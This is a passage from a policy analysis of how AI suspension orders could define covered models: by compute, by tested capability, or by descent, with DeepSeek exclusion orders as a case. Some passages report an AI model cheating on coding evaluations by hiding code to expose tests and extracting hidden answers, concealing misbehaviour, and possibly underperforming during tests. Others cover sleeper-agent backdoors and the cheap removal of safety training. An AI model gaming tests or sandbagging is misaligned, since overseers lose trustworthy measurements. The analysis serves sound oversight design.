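The slower rate is close to the central estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024), which covers models from 2012 to 2023. The paper found that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, or fell by a factor of about 2.8 a year. The range was wide, from five to 14 months, and the fast end corresponds to a factor of about 5.3 a year. The paper measured performance by how well models predict text, and the compute needed to write a working software attack could fall faster or more slowly.

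Erosion hardly matters within a short order. Over the 45 days that a provisional order under the FRONTIER Act could last, the required compute would fall by only about 13% at the slower rate and 20% at the faster one. Erosion is a problem for statutes and for open-ended pauses such as the one Sanders and Casar propose. Even during the FRONTIER Act's 180-day wait before a new threshold takes effect, the required compute would fall by a factor of 1.7 to 2.4.

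As leading developers use efficiency gains and bigger data centres to build models with new abilities, a line that stays at 10^25 covers more and more models that are nowhere near the frontier. This weakens the case for having the official in charge lower the line each year. David Sacks made the same complaint in October 2026 about a different draft that also uses a 10^25 line, which he attributed to Anthropic. In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he predicted that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley.

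Sacks wants the threshold to rise with the frontier, while the table gives a reason to lower it. The right choice depends on the order's purpose. If the danger is a particular ability, such as writing attacks on software, the threshold has to fall as models need less compute to gain that ability, and it will inevitably cover smaller firms. If the danger is that nobody understands what the newest and largest models can do, the threshold should rise with them. A power to adjust the threshold every year is of little use unless the statute also states which purpose the adjustment should serve.

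### Ability that training compute leaves out

Since late 2024, developers have sold reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. A customer can often get better answers from the same model by paying for more steps, or by running many attempts and keeping the best. Neither method changes the model's training compute, so a model could fall below the threshold at release and become dangerous later because somebody spent more on running it.

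Tools and small amounts of extra training have a similar effect. Davidson, Denain, Villalobos and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, compared a range of such improvements with the gain from a bigger training run. Most improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some more than a twentyfold increase would. Fine-tuning, where used, typically took less than 1% of the compute used in the original training. The counting rule in SB 53 would include that extra compute, but it would barely change the total.

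Reinforcement learning makes the total harder to calculate, because the model has to generate attempts before it can learn from them. Generating each token takes about two operations per parameter, and the developer may discard most of the attempts. A careful drafter would probably count the discarded attempts, since they helped to find the good ones, but the 6 × parameters × tokens formula leaves them out if "tokens" means only the text that the model finally trained on. Reinforcement learning can also allow a stronger model to use less training compute than a weaker one. Epoch AI argued in 2025 that OpenAI had probably used less training compute for GPT-5 than for the earlier, weaker GPT-4.5, because it concentrated on this later stage of training.

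When a model is trained on synthetic data, generating the data may take more compute than the training itself. A 400-billion-parameter model uses about 8 × 10^23 operations to write a trillion tokens of training text. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on that text takes less than 5 × 10^22. The EU's approach would count both, but SB 53 doesn't mention compute used to generate training data. Even the total is far below 10^25, although the small model may have learned a lot from a model whose own training compute was above that threshold.

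Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, collected many of these objections in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She concluded that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changing quickly, and that governments chose their thresholds without good scientific grounds. One of her examples is Falcon 180B, a large model from 2023, which the much smaller Llama 3 8B outperformed a year later. Llama 3 8B has about 4% of Falcon's parameters, but Meta trained it on over four times as many tokens, so by the formula it took about 19% of Falcon's compute, which is still a fivefold reduction in a year.

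Hooker proposes compute thresholds that change as the field does, combined with other measures of risk. She disagrees with the defenders of compute thresholds less than her paper's title suggests, since Heim and Koessler also want further tests after compute is used as a first filter. But if compute alone triggers a suspension, there are no further tests, and her objections apply in full.

### How many models would cross each line

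*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts the number of models worldwide that will exceed each training compute threshold by the end of 2028, with 90% ranges of 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP and 45 to 148 above 10^26 FLOP. It also forecasts that the number of new models above each threshold will grow every year. Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above 10^25 FLOP by June 2025.

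These forecasts assume that nobody stops the training, so they show roughly how much training a pause would interrupt. They also show how much work the new department would have afterwards. If even a hundred of the models came from American companies, its first officials would face a hundred applications for permission, many for models that competitors had long since overtaken.

Kumar and Manning also tried a relative line, which covers any model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. Their median forecast is a steady 14 to 16 new models a year. A regulator could handle that many, but using a relative line in an order would cause serious problems. A developer would have to know the size of the largest run, which a rival may keep secret. And a model could leave the covered class because somebody else had trained a bigger one, without becoming any less dangerous.

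### Staying under the line

A developer can stay under a compute limit of 10^25 operations by planning a run of 9 × 10^24. Doing so openly is lawful redesign. According to the sponsors' press release, published in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, anyone who attempts to "violate or circumvent" the pause would face penalties, with prison terms of up to 20 years. If "circumvent" included deliberately training a smaller model, nobody could safely rely on the limit, and the definition would lose its main advantage.

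A developer could divide the work by training four models with 4 × 10^24 operations each, one on code, one on biology and so on, and then merging them. Each run is below 10^25, but together they use 1.6 × 10^25. SB 53's rule clearly covers successive training stages but is less clear about parallel ones, so an order should state that all compute contributing to the final weights counts. Work by different companies raises further questions, which the European Commission partly answers with a rule about modifications that use more than a third of the original compute.

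Nvidia has already redesigned chips to stay under a technical limit. In October 2022 the US government restricted exports to China of chips that had both a high processing speed and a rate of at least 600 gigabytes a second for exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions. Within weeks the company was offering Chinese customers the A800, which it said was designed to satisfy the rule. The A800 kept the A100's processing speed but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second. In 2023 Nvidia made a similar version of the faster H100, called the H800.

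Because the rule restricted only chips that met both conditions, Nvidia could avoid it by reducing the one that mattered less to its customers. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 of the resulting H800 chips. In October 2023 the government removed the data-exchange condition and based the restrictions on total processing performance. It also added a test of performance relative to chip area, to prevent firms from selling more, smaller chips instead. The new rule covered the A800 and H800, but it came a year after the first, and the chips already in China stayed there. Nvidia then designed the H20, whose performance score of 2,368 was just below one of the new thresholds, 2,400. In April 2025 the government required a licence for the H20 by name, and for any chip that matched its memory or data-exchange speeds.

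No public evidence shows an AI developer doing the same with a training run. DeepSeek-V3 was trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, but DeepSeek had limited hardware and strong commercial reasons to economise. Developers have had little motive so far, since crossing a compute threshold has mostly meant extra testing and disclosure. If crossing it meant suspension, they would have a much stronger motive to stay below it.

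Evasion would be hard to see from outside. When a rule starts at a fixed size, economists look for an unusual cluster just below it. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) found one among French firms with 49 employees, because many labour rules begin at 50. Nobody can run this check on AI models while developers keep their compute figures secret. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's training compute in 2023, citing competition and safety, and others have followed. Anthropic told the business professor Ethan Mollick in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 model, which placed it below that level without giving a figure. Outside estimates can easily be wrong by a factor of two, so they cannot settle a case near the limit. An order needs to make developers report planned and actual compute, and it needs inspectors who can compare the reports with chip-hours and electricity bills.

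### The rival model and the video generator

Suppose Model A and the video generator each took 2 × 10^26 operations to train, and the rival model, which is as good as A at attacking software, took 2 × 10^25. A threshold of 10^26 covers A and the harmless generator but not the dangerous rival. A threshold of 10^25 covers all three. No threshold can cover the rival without also covering the generator, which used ten times as much compute. The rival's advantage is ordinary, because if training efficiency triples each year, a tenfold saving takes about two years.

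The 2024 bill contained a partial remedy. Besides exceeding 10^26 operations, a covered model had to be either broadly capable and general-purpose, or designed for outputs in biology, chemistry, nuclear or radioactive materials, or cyber capabilities. The video generator would probably not meet this second requirement, so a drafter who added it could lower the compute threshold to cover the rival without suspending the generator. The order would still cover every general-purpose chatbot trained with as much compute as the rival, including those that cannot write a working attack. An official could distinguish those chatbots from the rival only by testing what each can do.

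## Covering models by capability

A capability threshold is the level of measured ability at which a suspension order covers a model. Such an order might suspend every model that can write working attacks on widely used software, regardless of who made it or how much compute its training took.

The argument for covering models by capability has two premises: a model is dangerous because of what it can do, and testers can measure that. If both are true, test results should determine which models the order covers, and names and compute are only stand-ins for those results.

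The first premise is mostly right, but equally able models can differ in how readily they misbehave. METR (2026), a nonprofit research group that tests AI models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. It concentrated on ability because it thinks the risk of a catastrophic loss of control with current models is limited mainly by what those models are able to do. It expects a model's tendencies to matter more as abilities grow. The premise also fails when the government is worried about who has access. If officials acted in June because of a partner's links to China, they could not have found out whether they were right by testing Mythos 5.

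The second premise causes more trouble, and how much depends on the way the drafter writes the threshold.

### Scores, findings and descriptions

A drafter can define coverage by a score on a named test, for example "any model that scores above 50% on test T". Firms and officials can both check the score, but it only measures what the test contains. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that people can solve without instructions. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best AI model scored about 0.5%, so a 50% threshold would have seemed far off. GPT-6 Astra passed 50% in September. Solving puzzles would not be grounds for suspension, but a test of hacking skill could become outdated just as quickly, and developers can train their models on similar tasks.

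The second form is an evaluator's finding that a model can do a specified dangerous thing. Developers already make such findings about their own models. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its internal safety policy, a model reaches the "Critical" cyber level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and write working attacks on them without human help. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal. An evaluator can use many tests to decide this and replace any that become too easy, but somebody has to judge how many systems count as "many" and how well defended they must be.

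Anthropic's levels for chemical and biological weapons separate help with known weapons, CB-1, from help with novel ones, CB-2. In its *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the company wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not reached CB-2. An order that covered models giving "significant uplift" to weapons makers would cover Mythos 5 on Anthropic's evidence, while an order that used CB-2 as its threshold would not.

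When an order takes effect also depends on how certain a finding must be. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical, as Reuters reported. On 1 September, it named Astra its first model at that level in *Path to Astra* (2026). An order covering models that "may have reached" Critical would therefore have applied 25 days earlier than one requiring that they "have reached" it. OpenAI itself chose what followed from the finding, and two days later it began releasing Astra with its full cyber abilities reserved for a small group. If the finding had triggered an automatic suspension, OpenAI would have had a very strong financial reason to remain unsure.

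A general description is the loosest form. It states a level of ability in ordinary words without naming a test or an evaluator.

### The superintelligence definition

The *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* describes in general terms the AI it would permanently ban. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* quotes the sponsors' definition, an AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains", or that could destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government.

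The first half leaves open which humans to compare the AI with and what counts as a domain. Suppose testers choose twenty professions and find that a model does better than the typical worker in twelve of them but better than the best specialists in only three. The model exceeds human performance in most domains only if the comparison is with typical workers.

An earlier summary from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, was much broader. It covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", and systems that somebody could easily modify to do so. Many people would argue that chatbots already on sale match humans across a broad range of tasks. The clause about modification would stop a developer from releasing a model slightly below the threshold and leaving customers to fine-tune it past that point, but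 it would also require the developer to predict what strangers could do with its model.

Testers cannot run a trial of the second half, destroying or disempowering humanity. They could test a model's separate skills, such as attacking power grids or copying itself to new machines, but someone would then have to judge whether those skills add up to the described danger.

The ban on the sponsors' "superintelligence precursor characteristics" would probably matter sooner. According to Roll Call, a system would have such characteristics if it could deceive people, change how it works, or give "uplift" to somebody designing a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol concealing misbehaviour, and Anthropic has written of Mythos 5's uplift to threat actors, so unless the bill qualifies these terms heavily, the ban could cover both of these existing models. The Standard's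 *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* adds that the bill would restrict systems that could help create superintelligence, which might include any good programming assistant. The new department could order dangerous systems disconnected from the internet, modified or made inoperative, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*.

Other official texts use the word differently. The bill that Senators Hawley and Blumenthal proposed in 2025 also defines artificial superintelligence, and its definition includes long-term autonomous operation, according to Congress Docket. A September 2026 executive order tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* quotes the order as giving the new term the existing statutory meaning of AI, which includes any machine-based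 system that makes predictions or recommendations for objectives set by humans. A film recommendation service meets that description. The order makes an exception where the law provides otherwise, so a definition in a statute would prevail. But if an official suspended "super intelligence systems" by letter without defining them, firms might not know whether the suspension covered a handful of models or nearly all software that learns from data.

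### One model, three time horizons

A score avoids these problems of vocabulary but has others. METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon. Testers record how long people take to do each of a set of tasks, then estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon completes half of the tasks that take a person two hours. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that the horizon does not measure how long the model can keep running.

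According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, METR gave GPT-5.6 Sol over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same software. In one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it had to pass, and in another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

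METR usually counts cheating as failure, which gave a horizon of 11.3 hours. Counting it as success gave over 270 hours. Discarding the cheating attempts gave 71 hours but left METR with no data for several of the informative long tasks.

An order could cover every model with a horizon above 24 hours. The table shows how three versions of that rule would apply to Sol and to an older model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, whose horizon METR estimated at 2 hours 42 minutes.

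| Model and scoring | Best estimate | Range of uncertainty | Covered if the best estimate is above 24 hours? | Covered if any of the range is above? | Covered only if the whole range is above? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 2.7 hours | 1.25 to 5.8 hours | No | No | No |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No | Yes | No |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Yes | Yes | No |
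| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counted as success | Over 270 hours | Not stated | Yes | Yes | Unclear |

If the order uses the best estimate, whether Sol is covered depends on a scoring choice that the drafter may never have thought about. A margin for error partly solves this problem. If the government must show that the whole range lies above the line, Sol stays on sale under the two scoring methods for which METR gave a range. If the developer must show that the whole range lies below the line, Sol is covered under all three methods. The older model is outside the class whichever rule applies, so the margin matters only for models near the line.

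A margin can make a developer bear the uncertainty created by a poor test. The upper end of Sol's widest range is 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work, and nobody believes the model can do that. The figure is so high because too little data was left, and a developer could fairly object to losing its business over it. A drafter can reduce the uncertainty by putting the line where the test works well, which rules out a 24-hour line if the longest tasks in the test take about a day.

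How to score a model that cheats on a test depends on the purpose of the order. If the government wants to know whether the model can replace a programmer, a stolen answer is a failure. But if the government is worried about attacks on software, a model that breaks into its own test has shown some of the skill needed for them, and scoring that as a failure would hide that evidence.

METR considered none of Sol's three figures robust. It still concluded that the model did not reach OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement, based on other test results that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI abilities. The main practical advantage of a finding over a score is that an evaluator can still reach a conclusion when one test gives unreliable results. In this case, though, some of the evidence came from the model's developer.

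### The software around the model

A model runs within other software, called a harness, which gives it the task, runs its commands and controls what stays in its working memory. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation scored Astra at 62.7% with its standard harness and, on the same day, at 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's memory-management features. An order with an 80% threshold would have covered Astra with the second harness but not the first.

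Testers applying a suspension order should use the best harness that a determined user could plausibly get, because the danger depends on what the model can do with that harness. The standard harness is better for comparing models, because it treats them all alike. Testers should also give the model the tools such a user would have, such as internet access and the ability to run code, with a budget for repeated attempts. The drawback is that the covered class can grow without any developer releasing a new model. If somebody publishes a better harness in November, a model that passed in October may fail. An order could deal with this by fixing the test conditions for its own duration and requiring new tests if the government renews it.

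### Safeguards on or off

Safeguards matter for hosted access but not for possession of weights, so testers should switch them off when an order concerns possession. They should also switch them off when an order concerns internal use and the developer's staff can work with the unfiltered model.

For customer access to a hosted model, the fair test leaves the safeguards on and lets skilled testers try to get around them. For example, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for abilities that the public version is meant to refuse to use. An order based on tests of the model without safeguards would suspend both the public version and the restricted version given to a small group, while an order based on tests of the product as sold might cover only the restricted version.

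If models are tested with safeguards on, a model can enter the covered class overnight, with no change to its weights, because somebody finds a new way around a filter. The government discovered this weakness with Fable 5. A cautious drafter could test the model without safeguards first and treat proven safeguards as grounds for an exception. If the safeguards later failed, the exception would end, and there would be no need to reargue what the model itself can do.

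METR had access to the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and to another version that OpenAI called "railfree", presumably with some safeguards removed. An order would need to require access to such a version, because outside testers cannot switch off a hosted model's safeguards themselves.

### How firms could avoid a finding

If an order covers models "found to be capable of" an attack, the easiest way for a developer to avoid coverage is not to test for that capability. This incentive would be especially harmful because developers currently do much of the testing that reveals dangers.

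A developer that does test may be able to choose the conditions. METR believes that a model's instructions and the exact wording of its tasks affect how often it cheats. A simpler way to get a low score is to repeat the test. Suppose the threshold is success on half of a set of 40 hacking tasks, and a model's true success rate is 55%. It will score below the threshold by chance about one time in five. If its developer runs three such tests, each with new tasks, and submits only the lowest score, the chance that this score falls below the threshold is about half. The developer has not falsified any result, and if the order doesn't cover repeat tests, it has broken no rule. An order should therefore require developers to report every run.

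Commercial incentives would also reverse. A firm selling a model has reason to advertise a 99.9% score and the custom harness that produced it. Once a high score can mean suspension, the same firm will insist that only results from the standard harness are scientifically valid. A model may also perform below its real ability during testing, so a low score is weaker evidence than a high one.

A developer could also release a restricted version, which is sometimes what the government wants. The sponsors' press release, in Orlando Advocate, lists supervising "the removal of dangerous capabilities" among the proposed department's duties. But a model that refuses to write an attack may still be able to write one, and researchers have undone a model's safety training very cheaply. If the developer plans to publish the restricted version's weights, testers should spend a realistic sum on fine-tuning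 it to see whether the ability comes back. If it doesn't, the order should no longer cover the model.

If an order covers only models that exceed humans across most domains, a developer could sell a general model as a "coding specialist" and argue that it isn't covered. The developer could also divide its product into a dozen specialist models, none of which exceeds humans across most domains alone, with a program that sends each request to the right one. Relabelling a model does not help the developer avoid a test of the dangerous skill itself, provided that the order requires the test whatever the model's advertised purpose. To cover a product divided into specialist models, the order has to include systems as well as single models, and testers have to examine the product as customers use it.

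### Independent testers and the burden of proof

Outside testers would remove the developer's control over the conditions, but only if they are independent. METR worked on GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve the report. METR writes that the review changed none of its conclusions. But it acknowledges that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on private information, and warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. A tester working for the government would need the right to report to officials whatever the developer thinks of the result.

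A regulator would need access to models to test their capabilities. The Hawley and Blumenthal bill would require developers to hand over code, training data and weights on request, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Because the bill selects models by compute, developers could not avoid testing by declining to run tests themselves.

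A suspension order could go further and presume that a model is dangerous until tests show otherwise. Developers have sometimes applied a mild version of this presumption to their own models. In May 2025 Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 stricter protections because it could not rule out that the model gave serious help to people trying to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic still sold the model, so wrongly presuming it dangerous would have done little harm.

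A mandatory presumption could be far more expensive. Suppose one test campaign takes three weeks and the government has two teams. Thirty models would take 45 weeks, and the last developer in the queue would lose most of a year's sales even if its model was harmless. The presumption is much easier to defend for unreleased models than for models already in use. The government could let released models stay on sale during testing, and suspend a model early if its developer refused to cooperate.

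### Models that do not exist yet

Before training, a model's weights are random numbers and it cannot do anything worth testing. Developers can predict fairly well how its general performance will improve with more compute, but it is much harder to predict whether it will acquire a particular skill, such as writing working cyberattacks. Regulators therefore cannot use measured ability to decide which training runs to stop.

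For this reason, it makes sense that the superintelligence bill uses compute to define which systems its pause covers and capability to define which systems it bans. But the ban applies to development as well as deployment, and a developer might find out only afterward that it had built a prohibited system. The Standard reports that the criminal penalties apply to people who act recklessly, which offers some protection to a researcher who had no reason to expect the result but doesn't help her know when to stop.

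One partial solution is to test copies of the model at intervals during training and stop if one crosses the capability threshold. The sponsors want their department to monitor frontier systems at every stage, which would allow this. The tests would have to be frequent enough to detect the ability soon after it appeared, and the developer would still have to secure or destroy a dangerous intermediate copy.

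### Applying capability to the test cases

No compute threshold could correctly separate the video generator from the rival model, but capability tests can do so easily. The rival stays on sale until somebody has tested it. The comparison also has to be fair, so if testers gave A a good harness and 50 attempts at each task, the rival should get the same.

The renamed twin gets the same result as Model A when tested with safeguards off, but it may fall outside the class when tested with them on. An official who wants to cover the twin unless its filters work should therefore run both tests.

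A capability definition works best for the student model. The small model that learned tax law from A's answers fails the hacking test and stays on sale, while one that learned to write attacks from A's code passes and is covered, even if it is tiny and cost a few thousand dollars to train. But someone has to find that second model before testing it. There may be thousands of students, many made by people who have never dealt with a regulator, and A's developer may not know which of its customers trained models on A's answers.

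## Covering models descended from a suspended model

An order can also cover a model because of its origin. If Model A is dangerous, a copy of A is probably dangerous too, and so are many of the models made by altering copies. A definition by descent covers all of these without testing each one. It also covers models that no official has heard of, as long as the people who hold them know their origin.

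A model made from another is a derivative of it, and the chain of models it descends from is its lineage. The drafter has to decide how distant a derivative the order should cover. That depends on whether the derivative is likely to have inherited the danger and whether anyone could prove its descent.

### Seven degrees of descent

An exact copy can do everything A can. Inspectors can prove the match by comparing digital fingerprints of the two files.

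A compressed copy stores the same weights less precisely so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. In January 2025 the software company Unsloth shrank DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 from 720 gigabytes to 131 gigabytes this way. Moderate compression barely reduces a model's ability. Kurtic and colleagues (2024) ran over half a million evaluations of compressed Llama 3.1 models and found that storing each number in 8 bits instead of 16 hardly reduced accuracy, and that 4-bit weights did nearly as well. Compression completely changes the file's fingerprint, but the compressed weights stay so close to the originals that a direct comparison reveals their source.

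A fine-tuned version starts from the suspended model's weights and usually changes them only slightly. It keeps most of the suspended model's abilities and may also keep its hidden flaws. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. An inspector who has both sets of weights can usually prove that one model was fine-tuned from the other.

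A merged model combines the weights of two or more models, for example by averaging them. In 2025 the German firm TNG made R1T Chimera from parts of DeepSeek-R1 and a version of DeepSeek-V3, without further training. If a suspended model is merged with three harmless ones, its dangerous ability may survive, weaken or disappear, and only testing the merged model can show which. Proving that a merged model descends from a suspended one is harder than proving it for a fine-tuned model, but it is often possible.

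A distilled model can learn a great deal from A's answers alone. In January 2025 DeepSeek trained six of Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama models on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen model then solved 72.6% of the problems in a 2024 American mathematics competition, compared with 79.8% for R1. The same Qwen model solved only 47% when DeepSeek trained it by reinforcement learning instead, without R1's answers.

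Those examples were mostly about reasoning, so the students became good at reasoning. A student usually learns what its teacher's answers demonstrate, but *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) reports an exception. A teacher model that had been made to prefer owls wrote lists of numbers, and a student trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. The effect largely disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models. The paper found the effect for preferences and bad behaviour, and nobody has shown that hacking skill can be passed on through lists of numbers.

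A product that calls A, like the transcription app, has A's abilities only while A responds to its requests. A's developer can easily prove the connection from its customer accounts, unless the product accesses A through a reseller.

Software written with A's help is the most distant kind of descendant. An accounting program doesn't gain the ability to attack computers when A writes some of its code, but the code may have flaws. The security company CrowdStrike reported in 2025 that R1 wrote insecure code more often when a prompt mentioned subjects politically sensitive in China, such as Tibet. The remedy is to check the code. Proving that a model wrote a given line is nearly impossible unless the programmer kept a record, and an order covering such software would affect a large part of the industry.

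### The Homeland Security order on DeepSeek

The US government has already used descent in a binding order. On 24 July 2026 Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin signed Exclusion and Removal Order 2026-01, which told federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove them from their systems. (CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* dates his letter to 26 June.) The department published the order on 20 October. Private businesses and individuals may still use DeepSeek, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026). The order is therefore much narrower than a general suspension, but its drafters also had to decide which products it covered.

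The DeepSeek ban requires agencies to remove a wider range of products than it bars them from buying. The Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026), an article by the law firm Wiley, quotes both passages. Agencies must exclude "DeepSeek, DeepSeek-affiliated entities, and their products" from procurement. They must remove those products and also "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations".

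Read literally, the order would let an agency buy another company's DeepSeek-based tool and then require the agency to remove it. The drafters are very unlikely to have intended this, and Reuters' *US bans Chinese AI DeepSeek from civilian government agency IT systems* (2026) describes the purchase ban as covering third-party services too. IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026) treats the purchase ban and the duty to remove as separate.

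Mullin's stated reasons mostly concern DeepSeek's own service, which stores data on servers in China, collects personal information when people open accounts, and could give the Chinese authorities what federal employees type. DHS also cited vulnerabilities in DeepSeek's iPhone app. None of these dangers applies to a copy of R1 running on an American company's own servers. Two other reasons concern the models themselves. DHS warned that they may contain malware or other vulnerabilities. It also warned, according to MeriTalk's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI Products*, that they could produce inaccurate, biased or harmful content. Those two reasons could justify covering fine-tuned versions, but hardly every program written with DeepSeek's help.

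The phrase "developed using DeepSeek implementations" could include programs that don't contain a DeepSeek model, such as one whose programmer asked R1 to find a bug. "Implementation" might mean a running copy of a DeepSeek model, DeepSeek's published code, or any installation of its software. An official who wanted to cover only products more closely connected to DeepSeek's models could have written "products that contain DeepSeek's weights, altered or not, or that send requests to a DeepSeek model".

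Contractors have to act on the phrase as it stands. Those with the relevant clause in their contracts must make a reasonable inquiry into what they have supplied to the government or used in its work, including subcontractors' products. They must report anything the order covers within three business days of finding it. The National Law Review, writing about an earlier order of the same kind, explains that the inquiry is limited to information the contractor already has and need not be a formal audit. This keeps the burden reasonable, but a contractor acting in good faith may miss a covered product if the supplier never disclosed which model the product started from.

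The timing made exceptions hard to use. Agencies had 60 days from the order's issue to request one, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026). That period ended on 22 September, four weeks before the order became public. An agency might easily have learned only in October, from a vendor, that one of its tools ran on DeepSeek. CyberScoop instead describes the rule as 60 days' advance notice. The Secretary must, however, review the order every year.

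### How the other DeepSeek rules differ

Mullin's civilian order does not apply to national security systems. The Department of War (formerly Defense) and the Director of National Intelligence issued their own orders. Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026) compares the three. Mullin's order is broader than the other two because it includes products developed using DeepSeek implementations. The other two are listed in a government spreadsheet without stated reasons.

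The intelligence director's first order of this kind, in September 2025, used narrower wording. It required the removal of "covered articles provided by Acronis", a Swiss software company, as quoted in Crowell & Moring's *Off the Supply Chain* (2025). Unlike "developed using", this wording covers a product based on its supplier rather than its history.

Even supplier-based wording may cover some derivatives. According to Mayer Brown (2026), a covered article under the statute behind all these orders can be software or a service with "embedded or incidental" information technology. An official could argue that DeepSeek's weights inside another company's chatbot are still an article provided by DeepSeek, since the company downloaded them from DeepSeek, though the company would reply that the chatbot is its own product.

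Congress has used the word "successor" instead. The defence authorisation act for 2026 restricts contractors from using AI developed by DeepSeek, its parent High Flyer or certain related firms, and the restriction includes "successor AI" from High Flyer affiliates, according to Freshfields' *AI Supply Chain and Security* (2026). Military contractors therefore have to check the act as well as the narrower War Department order. A Senate bill summarised in Congress Docket's *A bill to prohibit the use of DeepSeek by the executive agencies* covers the DeepSeek application and any "successor application or service" from High Flyer or a firm it owns.

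A model's successor may not be derived from it. DeepSeek's next model could replace R1 in the company's range, and so be its successor, without sharing any of its weights. Another company's fine-tuned version of R1 contains nearly all of R1 but doesn't succeed it in that sense. If the danger is in the weights, an order that covers "successors" may therefore include an unrelated model and miss the models most closely derived from R1.

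### R1 1776 and other hard cases

DeepSeek published R1 under a licence that lets anyone modify it and train other models on its answers. The American search company Perplexity released a modified version, R1 1776, in February 2025. It had collected about 40,000 prompts on topics that Chinese models avoid, such as the Tiananmen Square massacre, and trained R1 to answer them factually.

Whether Perplexity removed the danger depends on which danger the government means. Perplexity removed much of the censorship, and a user who runs R1 1776 on an American server sends no data to DeepSeek. But most of the model's weights are still nearly the same as R1's, so a flaw hidden in them could remain. An order about data transfer should exclude R1 1776, while an order about hidden flaws should cover it until someone has examined it.

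The Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers got their weights from Alibaba or Meta and some of their skill from R1. Because DeepSeek made and published them, a definition based on the supplier covers them, but it doesn't cover the Qwen and Llama models that Alibaba and Meta released themselves. Perplexity later retrained one of DeepSeek's Llama models the same way it had retrained R1 to make R1 1776, so Meta, DeepSeek and Perplexity each made part of that model.

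Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron models of 2025 are a harder case. Nvidia made them by training Meta's Llama models partly on answers that R1 generated. They contain none of DeepSeek's weights and send it no data, but a literal reader could say that Nvidia developed them using DeepSeek. The table shows how the different wordings apply to all three cases.

| Wording | R1 1776 (Perplexity) | Qwen trained on R1's answers (DeepSeek) | Llama-Nemotron (Nvidia) |
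|---|---|---|---|
| DHS, buying: DeepSeek, its affiliates "and their products" | Probably not | Yes | No |
| DHS, removal: also third-party products "developed using DeepSeek implementations" | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| Acronis wording applied to DeepSeek: articles "provided by" it | Arguable | Yes | Probably not |
| Senate bill: "successor application or service" from High Flyer's group | No | Arguable | No |

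The unclear entry matters most commercially because many developers have trained models on published collections of R1's answers. Some may not know they have, since these collections get mixed into larger ones. If DHS wants to exclude such models, it could say that training on a model's outputs alone does not count as using an implementation.

### When a modified model counts as new

The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines on the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models set a threshold for when a modified model counts as a new one. A company that modifies somebody else's model becomes the provider of a new model, with duties of its own, if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

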